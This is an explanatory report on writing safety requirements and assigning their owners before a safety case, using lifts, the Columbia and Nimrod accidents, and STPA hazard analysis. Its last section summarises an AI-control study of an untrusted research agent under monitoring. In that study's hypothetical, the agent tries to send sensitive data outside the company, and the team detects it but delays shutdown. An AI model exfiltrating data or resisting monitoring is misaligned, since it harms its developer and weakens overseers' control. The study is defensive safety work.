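# Specifying AI safety requirements and assigning their owners before building a safety case

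## What a safety requirement is and why it comes before a safety case

A safety requirement states what a system, a component or a team must or must not do to prevent or limit a named hazard. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as an open lift shaft, a sensor that can give an autopilot a false reading, or an AI training workload that can reach the live internet. A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries have long used both. By 2024, researchers, governments and AI developers had taken up the idea of safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems.

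A safety case starts with requirements. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives that the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The objectives are requirements. In the paper's worked sketch, the objective is that the system poses no unacceptable risk, where "unacceptable risk" means a probability of 10⁻⁷ or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The rest of the case supports that objective. If the objective is wrong, or if somebody wrote it after seeing the test results, sound evidence does not correct the problem.

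Safety cases developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance had traditionally meant following design rules for particular products. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push developers to assess their systems comprehensively. Readers of a safety case are instead meant to assume that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Most practitioners think they do, but some critics think they create false assurance.

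### The conventional engineering sequence

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes, in eight steps, the traditional process that leads up to a safety case, with aircraft flight control as the main example. Bloomfield and Rushby are outsiders to AI who work on the assurance of critical systems, and they were among the first to propose structured safety cases. They wrote the paper for a UK AI Safety Institute conference in November 2024.

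1. **Environment.** Engineers describe the world in which the system will work. For an autopilot that covers the aeroplane, the weather, the sensors and how often they fail, and the people and other systems it deals with.
2. **System requirements.** They state what the system is to do, in terms of its effects on that environment: in altitude-hold mode, keep the aeroplane within some range of altitude. How it does so comes later.
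3. **Hazard analysis.** They look for circumstances in which the environment and the system requirements together could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down when nobody commanded it.
4. **Safety requirements.** They constrain the system requirements and set tolerable failure rates. In civil aviation, for instance, no single fault may bring about a catastrophic failure.
5. **Requirements validation.** They check that the safety requirements eliminate or mitigate all the hazards.
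6. **System specification.** They describe how the system is to work.
7. **Implementation and verification.** They build it, and establish that the specification and the finished system satisfy the safety requirements.
8. **Assurance case** (the broader term for a safety case). They argue that all of the above is enough to support the top-level safety claim, and a decision-maker uses the argument in deciding whether the system may operate.

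The process repeats until no further changes are needed, because later work can reveal new hazards. If engineers add a fire suppression system to address the hazard of a fire in the electronics bay, that system can itself fail, so the hazard analysis has to cover its failures too. An engineer who is halfway through the specification, or even the code, may also find a circumstance that could be hazardous. The engineer reports it to the systems engineers, who may add a hazard and a safety requirement, and validation starts again.

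Verification checks whether a system meets its requirements, while validation checks whether those requirements are the right ones. (Some systems engineers also use "requirement verification" to mean checking that a requirement is well written.) Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, even though the methods in use are fairly elementary: code review, static analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. They trace the failures to requirements validation and the steps that inform it. Their example is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which a flight-control function called MCAS acted on a faulty reading of the aircraft's angle to the airflow, and nobody had dealt properly with the hazard of a single bad sensor. They give no tally of accidents to support the claim, and it can only sensibly refer to failures of engineered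 systems, since aircraft also crash because of poor maintenance and crew error. Even that narrower claim is a good reason to spend effort on requirements, because a system can meet all its requirements and still be dangerous.

### One requirement, field by field

"The door shall be safe" is useless as a requirement for a lift door. No test could show that a door fails it, and two engineers could read it differently, one thinking of trapped fingers and the other of the drop behind the door.

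The lift industry has much better requirements. *Safety at Lift Landings* (2018), a guidance note from the British lift trade association LEIA, says the interlock on landing doors must prevent two things: a landing door opening when the car is not there, and the car moving away before every landing door is closed and locked. The EU's Lifts Directive (2014) makes nearly the same demands law, with two refinements. The interlock must work "during normal operation", and it must stop the car from starting "whether or not deliberately activated", which covers a stray electrical signal as well as a pressed button. The directive also allows a car to make small levelling movements with the doors open, inside a specified zone and at a controlled speed. Without this exception, the requirement would forbid something lifts need to do, and somebody would eventually ignore it.

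Much of the skill in writing requirements is turning vague statements into testable ones. NASA's *Technical Requirements Definition*, a section of its systems engineering handbook, gives an example from rocketry. The first draft says that the thrust vector controller, the mechanism that swivels an engine to steer, shall provide control in pitch and yaw. The team then replaces this with requirements that engineers can check on a test stand. The controller must swivel the engine by at most 9 degrees (±0.1), at no more than 5 degrees a second (±0.3), and supply a force of 40,000 pounds (±500). Requirements this precise can still be wrong, and only validation would show whether 9 degrees is the right angle.

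A requirement's record needs more than the sentence itself, because people will later need to know where the requirement came from and whom to ask about it. *System Requirements Definition*, an article by Katz, Wheatcraft and Ryan in an online reference work for systems engineers, recommends storing several attributes with each requirement, including its rationale, source, criteria for passing verification, owner and status. For a safety requirement, the record also needs to name the hazard, the components that will implement the requirement and the approver. In the example record for the lift below, the text and source follow the directive, while the job titles, test and status are illustrations.

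| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text | During normal operation, the lift shall prevent the car from starting to move, whether or not anyone has commanded it, unless all landing doors are shut and locked. Exception: speed-controlled levelling within the specified landing zone. |
| Source hazard | The car moves off while a landing door is open, and a person falls into the shaft or the car crushes them. |
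| Reason | People take an open landing door to mean that a stationary car is level with the floor (LEIA). Legal source: Lifts Directive, Annex I, point 2.3 (EU). |
| Implementing components | Lock on each landing door; electrical safety circuit; drive controller. |
| Owner | The lead engineer for door systems, by name. |
| Acceptance criterion | At each landing in turn, with that door open and then shut but unlocked, and all other doors locked, testers command a start 50 times and inject a false start signal 50 times. The car never moves, apart from permitted levelling. |
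| Approver | The manufacturer's head of safety, by name. |
| Status | Approved; tests on the prototype outstanding. |

The acceptance criterion is the measurable result that counts as meeting the requirement, and the team sets it before the test. Sometimes nobody knows the right value yet, and leaving it open is much better than making up a number to complete the form. Katz and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to write "to be determined", assign someone to find the value, and keep count of the values still missing.

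None of the three components in the table can satisfy the requirement alone, so the engineers break it down into derived requirements, which are more specific statements that together deliver the original. For example, the lock shall signal "locked" only when its bolt is fully engaged, and the safety circuit shall cut power to the drive whenever any lock stops signalling. (NASA's glossary uses "derived" more widely, for requirements that arise from constraints or from the chosen design. This report uses the narrower sense from here on.) Allocation is assigning each requirement to the component or team that must implement it. Some quantities must be divided during allocation. If the power must be off within a certain time of a lock opening, the lock, the circuit and the drive each get part of that time, and giving one more leaves less for the others.

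Traceability is the set of recorded links from hazard to requirement to component to test result, which can be followed in both directions. Following them down from a hazard, a reviewer can see whether anything has been done about it. Following them up is more useful in everyday work. For example, if a supplier offers a cheaper lock with a slower signal, the door engineer can trace the lock to its time budget and the hazard behind it, a falling passenger, and see which tests to repeat before agreeing to the change.

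### Owning, implementing, checking and accepting

The lift record has one line for an owner and another for an approver, and these involve several jobs that people tend to confuse. The requirement owner is the named person answerable for the requirement being met and kept current. The owner need not build anything. A supplier may implement the requirement by making the lock, and another team by writing the controller software, but the owner has to notice if the building's use changes and the old test no longer makes sense.

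Checking is separate work, and for lifts the law requires an outside organisation to do part of it. The EU's lifts directive lists devices for locking landing doors among the safety components of a lift. In the directive's type examination, an independent organisation called a notified body studies the technical design and a specimen, tests it or has it tested, and either issues a certificate or refuses with detailed reasons. The notified body must keep the file for 15 years. The manufacturer issues a declaration of conformity stating the signatory's name and function. Bloomfield and Rushby note that requirements for a checker's independence vary with how critical the system is.

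The approver signs off a requirement, or the evidence for it, and can settle disputes about it. This takes more authority than ownership does. If the door engineer owns a requirement and wants another month of testing, but the sales director wants to ship, someone has to be able to overrule one of them. The approver may also grant a waiver, a recorded decision to proceed although a requirement is not met. Who should hold that power was a central question after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The lift directive allows a milder exception, which changes the prescribed solution but still requires the risk to be avoided. Lifts normally need a refuge space beyond the car's extreme positions so that nobody there gets crushed, but some existing buildings have no room for one. National authorities may then give prior approval for other means of avoiding the same risk.

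Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, and someone must explicitly accept it. In the lift example, some of it arises outside "normal operation", because maintenance workers sometimes have to open a landing door with no car behind it. The interlock does not fully protect them, and LEIA wrote its note for the people who arrange and carry out such work. NASA defines acceptable risk as risk that the project, its governing authority and its customers understand and agree needs no further specific mitigation. Engineers can estimate the residual risk, but Bloomfield and Rushby describe whether it is tolerable as a social and political question about who bears the risk and who gets the benefit. The decision to accept it should therefore not simply be left to an engineer who wants to finish the work.

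### Why the requirement has to come first

Suppose the lift company skipped all this, built the lift, and then asked a consultant for a safety case. The consultant finds a log of 100,000 door closings without a jam and writes the claim "the doors close reliably". The claim is true and the evidence for it is excellent, but it doesn't show whether the car can leave with a door open. Nobody tested that, because nobody had written down that it mattered. When a safety case is written after the system is built, its writer can choose claims to fit the evidence that already exists, and readers won't notice the gaps because they see only the claims that were included.

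This can happen without dishonesty. Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the primary hazards of assurance work. One of their defences is to separate what a test measured from what people want to conclude from it. Getting from a measured claim, such as "we ran this kind of test and found no errors", to a useful one, such as "the program contains no unreachable code", needs its own justification. They also ask how far the evidence would support the opposite conclusion. Both habits help, but they start from a claim that somebody has already chosen. A written requirement based on a hazard lets a reviewer object that the claim itself is the wrong one. The official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006 found much to criticise in a safety case that started from the belief that the aircraft was safe anyway.

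European lift law requires manufacturers and installers to assess the risks of their products first, and then to design and construct them taking account of the assessment. Real project teams never know all their requirements at the start, and the loops in the engineering sequence allow for this. Teams usually manage later changes by setting a baseline. Once the interested parties have agreed on a set of requirements, NASA puts it under configuration control, so that changes go through a process and leave a record. The team must still set each acceptance criterion before running the test that uses it. If the team relaxes the criterion afterwards, anyone can then see the change and ask who agreed to it.

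People need not leave the safety case itself until last. Buhl and colleagues recommend sketching the argument during development, so that safety goes into the design instead of being "tagged on at the end". A sketch is also a good way to discover that a requirement is missing. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against writing safety requirements as constraints in a running prototype, because this raises implementation questions too early.

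### What is different about frontier AI

A large AI model's behaviour results from training on data and rewards, and nobody writes down in advance what it will do in each situation. Conventional verification relies on understanding how the implementation works in every circumstance, which Bloomfield and Rushby observe is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. That leaves testing from the outside, including red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that such methods provide very low confidence.

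General-purpose models cause a second difficulty, at the other end of the sequence. Unlike an autopilot, a model that anyone may use for anything has no known environment, so its developer struggles to describe the environment, analyse the hazards or write the safety requirements. Much of that work falls to whoever builds a particular application. Aviation avoids the problem by refusing to certify parts out of context. The US regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and looks at software only in its role within a specific aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest taking a set of representative applications and running the full process on each. That would produce real requirements for those applications, but it is unclear how well a few applications can represent everything that users will do.

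Capabilities also emerge during training. Unlike a lift manufacturer, an AI developer often learns what its product can do only by testing it, and may learn more after release when users find better ways of prompting it. Requirements can therefore go out of date faster than the system's documentation. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues include a margin for a year's expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and require a new safety case once the system has used up that margin.

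Their paper also shows how easily available evidence can influence which claims developers make. They expected early safety cases for frontier AI to rest on "inability" arguments, which hold that a system is too weak to cause catastrophic harm and use capability thresholds in place of direct measures of risk. Developers already had tests for dangerous capabilities, but no well-established way to support the alternatives, such as arguing that controls would contain a dangerous model or that the model would reliably avoid doing harm even though it could cause it. Starting from what developers can test is reasonable, but according to the paper, this approach will not last as models become more capable. Its authors also insist that a developer must justify its thresholds as well as show that its model stayed below them. Engineers would call checking that the model is below the threshold verification,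 and checking that the threshold is in the right place validation.

Lift manufacturers can use harmonised standards that draw on decades of debate about locks and doors. According to the European Commission's *Lifts* page, following these standards is voluntary, but a product that meets one is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methodology for frontier AI safety cases and expected experts to keep disagreeing about what an adequate one would contain. With few agreed standards to derive requirements from, an AI developer has to write many of its own, so who approves them matters more than it does for a lift.

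These difficulties are less severe when the system is a training run or an internal test, because the developer owns the network, the machines and the tools, and can describe that environment about as well as a lift maker can describe a shaft. The developer can also choose which component a requirement applies to. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that when engineers can give only weak assurance for one component, the design must generally include another that compensates, such as a "guard", a simple and strongly assured check that runs alongside. "The workload shall not reach the live internet" is a poor requirement for a model whose behaviour nobody can specify, but it is ordinary engineering when allocated to the network around the model and given an owner and a test.

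## Columbia and Nimrod: two accidents that changed who owns safety requirements

The space shuttle programme had written requirements for the hazard that destroyed Columbia. Designers had to prevent the vehicle from shedding ice or other debris that could endanger the crew. A stricter rule covered the External Tank, the large fuel tank that the orbiter (the winged spacecraft) rode on during launch. It allowed no debris to come off the tank's critical zone, except from normal wear of the insulation in the heat. The rule had to be strict because the orbiter's heat shield was fragile. Its tiles and panels were only required to withstand impacts below 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip falling off a table.

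On 16 January 2003, 81.7 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external tank and hit the front edge of Columbia's left wing. During re-entry on 1 February, hot air entered through the breach and melted the wing's aluminium structure. The orbiter broke up, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gave as much weight to NASA's history and organisation as to the foam. The board found that NASA had not met its debris requirements on any shuttle mission.

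### How NASA came to accept the foam

Technicians replaced more than 300 tiles after the first shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers said afterwards that they would have struggled to clear Columbia for that flight if they had known how much debris the tank would shed. Across the programme, orbiters returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles, and the Board concluded that foam had probably caused most of them. Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam, shaped by hand, that covered one of the fittings joining the orbiter to the tank. The ramp shed foam on at least seven flights, or about one in ten of those with usable pictures.

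When NASA managers recorded an "In-Flight Anomaly", someone had to resolve the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. But after the first known ramp loss, in 1983, managers closed the anomaly because technicians had repaired the orbiter's tiles, and the readiness documents did not mention correcting the cause. In 1992, after the ramp area lost a piece about 26 by 10 inches, two offices closed the same event on incompatible grounds. The office responsible for integrating the shuttle's parts called it an "accepted risk", which the programme defined as a real threat that was unlikely to recur. The tank project said it was not a safety issue. The first label was doubtful because foam loss was already recurring, and nobody had done the analysis to support the second.

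A serious warning had already come in 1988, when debris from a booster rocket, not foam, struck the orbiter Atlantis, leaving 707 marks and knocking off a tile. The tile happened to sit over a thick aluminium plate, and the mission's commander told the Board that without the plate the hot gas might have burned through.

In October 2002 the ramp lost a 240-cubic-inch piece, which gouged the foam on a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended recording an anomaly, as managers had done for every earlier ramp loss they had noticed. The programme's requirements control board, under the shuttle programme manager, decided against it. Its chairman instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause. The deadline slipped until after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's last.

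At the readiness review for the flight before Columbia's, the head of the tank project argued that the ramp's design had not changed, that experienced people had applied the foam, and that lost foam had never caused serious damage. The design had changed. NASA's headquarters safety office also estimated that the foam was 99 percent likely to stay on, but its calculation left out several known losses. Participants changed the label from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk", and the flight went ahead. Programme rules did not require anyone to discuss an open "action" at a readiness review, so the documents for Columbia's review contain nothing about the October foam loss.

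The Board used the sociologist Diane Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance" for the acceptance of events that are not supposed to happen. The debris requirement remained in force while managers treated each breach as a question about the next launch. A formal waiver of the requirement would have forced someone to explain why foam could safely hit an orbiter designed to withstand only an impact as small as a paper clip's. NASA also had no process for updating a hazard analysis after an anomaly, only after a change of design or component, so the hazard report behind the 2002 decision still relied on reasoning from 1992.

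### The programme set its own margins

The shuttle programme manager was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety, but also had to consider cost and schedule. If the flight after the October 2002 foam loss had slipped past early December, the space station crew would have exceeded their 180-day limit in orbit, and NASA would have missed its launch date for a major section of the station. Under that pressure, a manager could have preferred the weaker label without being reckless. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, in a news report by Graham Warwick.

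The Shuttle programme "bought" safety services from NASA's centres, so the people who were supposed to check it depended on it for funding, and that funding determined how much checking they did. One safety official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that NASA expected him to assess his own activities independently. The programme manager's own safety staff was one person.

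NASA had also accumulated waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 critical items whose failure would destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. It granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a component, so a waiver did not necessarily mean carelessness. But more than 36 percent of the waivers had gone ten years without review, so for those items NASA had largely stopped deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

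For comparison, the Board looked at organisations with better records. In the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which protects submarines against flooding, a programme manager cannot change a requirement without approval from both the final technical authority and the body that verifies compliance. The Naval Reactors programme goes further by making the technical authority itself responsible for safety, rather than leaving an outside safety office to oversee it. The Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Launches that the Aerospace Corporation independently verified for the US Air Force had a failure rate of 2.9 percent, against 14.6 percent for commercial launches.

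These comparisons are suggestive but not strong evidence. The Board picked the organisations partly because they had done well, and military and commercial launches may differ in many ways besides who checks them.

The Board told NASA to establish an independent technical engineering authority, responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them, and for a systematic approach to hazards throughout the shuttle's life. In the executive summary, which Spaceflight Now reproduced, the Board called for "complete control over specifications and requirements, and waivers to them". Several outside reviews since 1986 had recommended more independence for NASA's safety organisations.

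### NASA's technical authority today

NASA (2013) traces both its technical authority and its protection of dissent to the Board's report. Under the present arrangement, set out in a governance directive (NASA, 2023), programme and project managers hold "programmatic" authority over budgets, schedules and results. "Technical" authority belongs to separate people in engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine, whom NASA appoints and funds independently of the projects they oversee. Their authority comes by formal delegation from the Administrator, the head of NASA. For engineering, it passes to the associate administrator, then the chief engineer, then the directors of NASA's centres, and finally to selected individuals.

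A manager who wants relief from a requirement must ask the organisation that set it, unless that organisation has formally delegated the decision. Management one level up hears about the request and can overrule the answer, and an approved request goes into the project's records. Accepting a safety risk takes agreement from several people:

- The relevant technical authorities must concur that the risk is acceptable, on the technical merits.
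- If human safety is at stake, the people who will take the risk, or their official spokesperson, must formally agree to it, along with their supervisors.
- The responsible programme, project or operations manager must formally accept it.

Under the old system, astronauts seem to have had no formal veto at this point, since the Board describes none in its account of the foam decisions.

NASA gives its technical authorities less than the "complete control" the Board wanted. They decide on waivers to their own technical baseline, but other requirements stay with whichever part of NASA set them, and the programme manager remains ultimately responsible for safety. However, the manager can no longer waive a technical requirement alone. *Waiver FAQs*, an archived NASA guide from the late 2000s, describes a technical authority's direction on its own requirements as binding on the programme, which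 could accept it or take the matter to a higher level.

NASA has since changed the top of this structure. ExecutiveGov reports that in a 2026 realignment, the associate administrator also became chief engineer, and the mission directorates began reporting directly to the Administrator. One fewer person therefore reviews an engineering dispute as it moves up. But the associate administrator no longer manages the mission directorates, so he may have less reason to favour their schedules.

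### How a formal dissent works

An engineer who thinks a decision is dangerous can use NASA's Formal Dissent process, which the technical authorities administer. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) notes that the agency called it "Dissenting Opinion" until 2020. The directive and related guidance describe the steps.

1. **Choosing to object.** Any team member may disagree with a decision and still support it, or disagree and raise a Formal Dissent. The disagreement has to be substantive, and the dissenter must judge the decision to be against NASA's interests and important enough for higher management to review. "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" does not qualify, according to an older set of training slides, NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*.
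2. **Asking for a record.** The dissenter must specifically request that NASA record the objection and resolve it through this process.
3. **Writing down the dispute.** The two sides jointly establish the facts on which they agree, then their separate positions, reasons and recommendations.
4. **Going up a level.** They present their views together to the next higher level of the authorities involved. If a project manager disagrees with an engineering authority, for instance, the dispute goes to the next level on both the programme and the engineering side.
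5. **Decision and appeal.** The managers at that level decide. If they overrule a lower authority's decision or reject the dissent, they must explain why to the person who raised it and to the managers above them. The dissenter can keep appealing, as far as the Administrator. A centre director can ask for a faster hearing at any level.
6. **Keeping track.** In a memo to its centres, NASA asked them to document every dissent and report it at least two levels of management above the original decision. Each centre must also keep a list showing the status of every dissent and how far it has gone.

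The procedure addresses a failure while Columbia was in orbit. Engineers at two NASA centres exchanged worried e-mails about the foam strike, but the messages never reached the mission management team. The team's managers also refused a request for pictures of the wing, so engineers had to prove that the orbiter was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The Board called this an inversion of the burden of proof. A formal dissent would have required the refusal to go up the management chain with reasons attached.

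The process might still have failed. Someone has to start it, and junior people are often unwilling to. The directive calls for a "timely" review but sets no deadline, and it does not suspend the disputed decision during the review. Columbia was in orbit for only 16 days. The Administrator, who makes the final decision, answers to the President for every aspect of NASA's mission and so cannot ignore budgets and schedules.

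### Nimrod: a safety case with the key hazard left open

RAF Nimrod XV230, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The defence manufacturer BAE Systems had recently drawn up a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. By then the RAF had flown Nimrods for more than thirty years, so BAE Systems and the project team were arguing for the safety of an aircraft already in service.

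Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, reviewed the loss for the government. In the *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, published in October 2009, he found that BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire involving a duct that carried hot air from the engines. BAE Systems had not properly assessed H73.

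At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the task properly and that they could sign it off. The project team relied on BAE to have done the analysis, and on QinetiQ, its adviser, to have noticed if BAE had not. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports. BAE had left many hazards with a recommendation for further work, which only makes sense if somebody else was going to do it. Each organisation could point to another's role, and nobody had the job of closing hazard H73 by a certain date.

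The team had a later chance to catch the problem in November 2004, when the same kind of duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". Aerossurance's summary of his criticisms includes pressure to make savings, a loss of technical skills, and airworthiness management becoming a part-time duty.

Overall, Haddon-Cave judged the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* page. In its 2009 *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failing to apply its own procedures and apologised. It also maintained that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", as quoted in *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Doubt about the exact cause does little to excuse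 the safety case, because failing to properly assess a catastrophic fire hazard would have been a serious defect even if XV230 had landed safely.

Haddon-Cave attacked a wider habit he called "paper safety", in which organisations produce documents about safety instead of working on it. The consultancy Risktec, in *The folly of 'paper safety'*, points out that the British military had introduced its safety case regime only in 2002, while other industries had been working on the same problem for longer. Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases" and making them succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". "Home-grown" matters most for ownership, because an operator that buys its safety case from a contractor may end up with a document that none of its own staff could defend.

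### Named duty holders

After the review, the Ministry of Defence created a separate regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, and made named officers, called duty holders, personally answerable for risk to life in the aircraft under their command. The delivery duty holder is close to the flying and is typically a station or force commander. Above them is an operating duty holder, and above that a senior duty holder, who heads the service. Each must keep the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. A duty holder who cannot do so with the money and powers available must refer the risk upwards.

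NASA took some power over requirements away from the people who run missions, while the British system makes the people who order the flying responsible for the risk. The British approach suits the Nimrod case, in which three organisations had a part in the safety document and no single person was clearly answerable for the fire hazard. It would have been a weaker remedy for the shuttle, whose programme manager was already answerable for safety, along with too many other things.

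### Independence without knowledge, ownership without means

Both accidents happened despite checkers who were formally independent. QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod, and the 99 percent estimate for the shuttle foam came from headquarters, outside the programme. Distance from the work is part of the problem, because outsiders often have to rely on analysis by the people they are checking. The Board described shuttle safety staff who could either rubber-stamp the programme's analyses or argue in a meeting where the other side "almost always has more information and analytic capability".

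Naval Reactors deals with this by investing heavily in its own expertise. Its director serves for at least eight years, key headquarters staff rotate through field posts, and the programme records the reasons for every technical requirement. NASA has sometimes accepted less separation to get closer to the detail. *Technical Authority Process*, an archived NASA presentation, describes an arrangement in which a project's engineering authority could also be its systems engineering manager, provided that nobody assessed their own work. That person would know the project very well, but would also work every day with colleagues whose waiver requests they might have to refuse.

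Independent review also takes time and money. In its 2023 directive, NASA wants to increase "decision velocity" and, with the technical authorities' agreement, cut each project's requirements to the minimum needed for safety and success. In 2018 a senior NASA council approved a plan for funding those authorities, in the *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan Decision Memo*, to define the minimum core that needed independent funding and identify both gaps and "potential overages". A safety organisation can shrink this way without anyone deciding to weaken it. The Columbia Board recalled that the inquiry into the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger had described a "silent safety" system, in which budget cuts had left too few resources and people and too little independence and authority.

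Naming an owner takes little effort by comparison, and may achieve very little on its own. After the 2002 foam loss, the tank project was assigned to find the cause and propose a fix by a set date. But the project could not stop the shuttle from flying, and when the date slipped, two missions launched anyway. A duty holder with no budget for repairs and no power to ground an aircraft would be in much the same position, although investigators would know whom to hold responsible.

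The shuttle's later record is weak evidence of whether NASA's reforms made it safer. After Columbia, NASA flew 22 more missions without losing an orbiter before retiring the fleet in 2011. But it had lost two orbiters in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 flights without a loss would have been about two in three.

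## Deriving requirements in stages from a hazard analysis

Someone has to work out what a safety requirement should be before anyone can own it. This usually starts with a hazard analysis, but that analysis can be out of date, like NASA's analysis of the shuttle foam, or unfinished, like BAE Systems' analysis of the Nimrod fire hazard. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way of doing the analysis in stages, so that each requirement has a recorded reason. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the method for engineers in any industry.

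Older methods mostly identify which components might fail, and how often. Leveson and Thomas argue that this misses accidents in which every component worked as designed. The Mars Polar Lander, for example, had sensors in its legs to detect landing so that its software could shut off the engines. Engineers expected false signals as the legs unfolded, but nobody put this in the software requirements. The software team had also decided to start the program early, to even out the load on the processor. The software interpreted the false signals as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

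### How the method works

An STPA team starts by listing losses, which are outcomes the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death or a leak of sensitive information. It then lists the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough, which is a narrower sense than "a potential source of harm". At a nuclear plant, for example, the release of radioactive material is a hazard because the designers can control it, whereas they cannot control the wind. Leveson and Thomas suggest a maximum of about ten hazards. They also warn against naming broken parts at this stage, because a team that writes down "brake failure" may overlook other reasons an aircraft might not stop.

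Inverting each hazard gives a system-level constraint. If the hazard is that aircraft come too close together in flight, the constraint is that they must keep a minimum distance. A second constraint is that if they do come too close, somebody or something must detect it and prevent a collision. Neither constraint specifies a device, since that would rule out better solutions before anyone had considered them.

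The team then draws a control structure, which is a diagram of who controls what. Controllers can be people, software or organisations. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up. The team gives each controller responsibilities that together should enforce the constraints, then works out what feedback each one needs to carry them out. In an aircraft's braking system, for instance, an automatic unit pulses the brakes during a skid, so it needs the speed of the wheels to detect the skid. The pilots must switch the unit off if it malfunctions, so they need fault reports. Drawing the diagram can reveal a controller that has to make a decision without the relevant information, or one that receives a warning but has no power to act on it.

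For every command in the diagram, the team asks how it could be dangerous. The slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* list four kinds of unsafe control action, illustrated here with aircraft brakes:

- **Nobody gives a command that safety requires.** The automatic unit does not brake after landing.
- **A controller gives an unsafe command.** The unit brakes during take-off, when the aircraft is already too fast to stop on the runway.
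- **The command comes too early or too late.** The unit waits until too little runway is left.
- **The command stops too soon or lasts too long.** The unit releases the brakes while the aircraft is still moving fast.

The last stage is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might do one of these things, or why a correct command might have no effect. In a 2012 accident in Moscow, for example, a Tupolev airliner touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. As a result, the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, would not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers would deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a road embankment. An engineer who had imagined this scenario could have written a requirement to prevent it, for example that the engines must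 not deliver high power after landing unless the reversers are in position.

Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lists flawed assumptions and missing design requirements among the causes that the method can help to anticipate. How well it does so is harder to establish. Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA uncovered all the scenarios that older methods did and many more, at much lower cost. But they are the method's leading advocates, and they refer readers to workshop presentations instead of describing the comparisons. A pilot study at Google is more concrete. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reports that two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind at least four major incidents. Fixing them in advance would probably have prevented the incidents. (Thomas co-wrote that study too.)

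### STPA applied to an AI deployment

Simon Mylius did his hazard analysis during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He analysed a hypothetical deployment from a safety case sketch that Korbak and colleagues published earlier in 2025, in which an AI company uses an AI agent for its own research. The agent works with valuable code and may not be trustworthy, so the company monitors it with software and human reviewers and has a team that can shut it down.

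Mylius listed six losses for the company and studied one, the unauthorised loss of intellectual property. He assumed that a threat model had already supplied 18 hazards and followed the one in which the agent sends sensitive data outside the company. He drew the control structure, applied the four questions to its commands, then picked four unsafe control actions and wrote a loss scenario for each.

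Some scenarios have causes that have little to do with the AI model. In one, the responsible team detects an attempted leak but delays the shutdown because the company wants its research finished. Security staff lack the authority to impose the shutdown on research leaders and persuade themselves that closer monitoring will be enough. In another, a safety command fails because of a software bug, and nobody notices because the designers provided no way to confirm that the command had worked. Mylius also questions the assumption that human reviewers are always reliable.

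Korbak and colleagues did not mean their sketch to be exhaustive, so these additions don't prove it wrong. But the delayed shutdown is a useful finding. A developer could have excellent evidence that its monitors detect leaks and still shut the agent down too late. The monitoring worked in this scenario, and the missing requirement concerns who may stop the agent, which the shuttle programme also got wrong.

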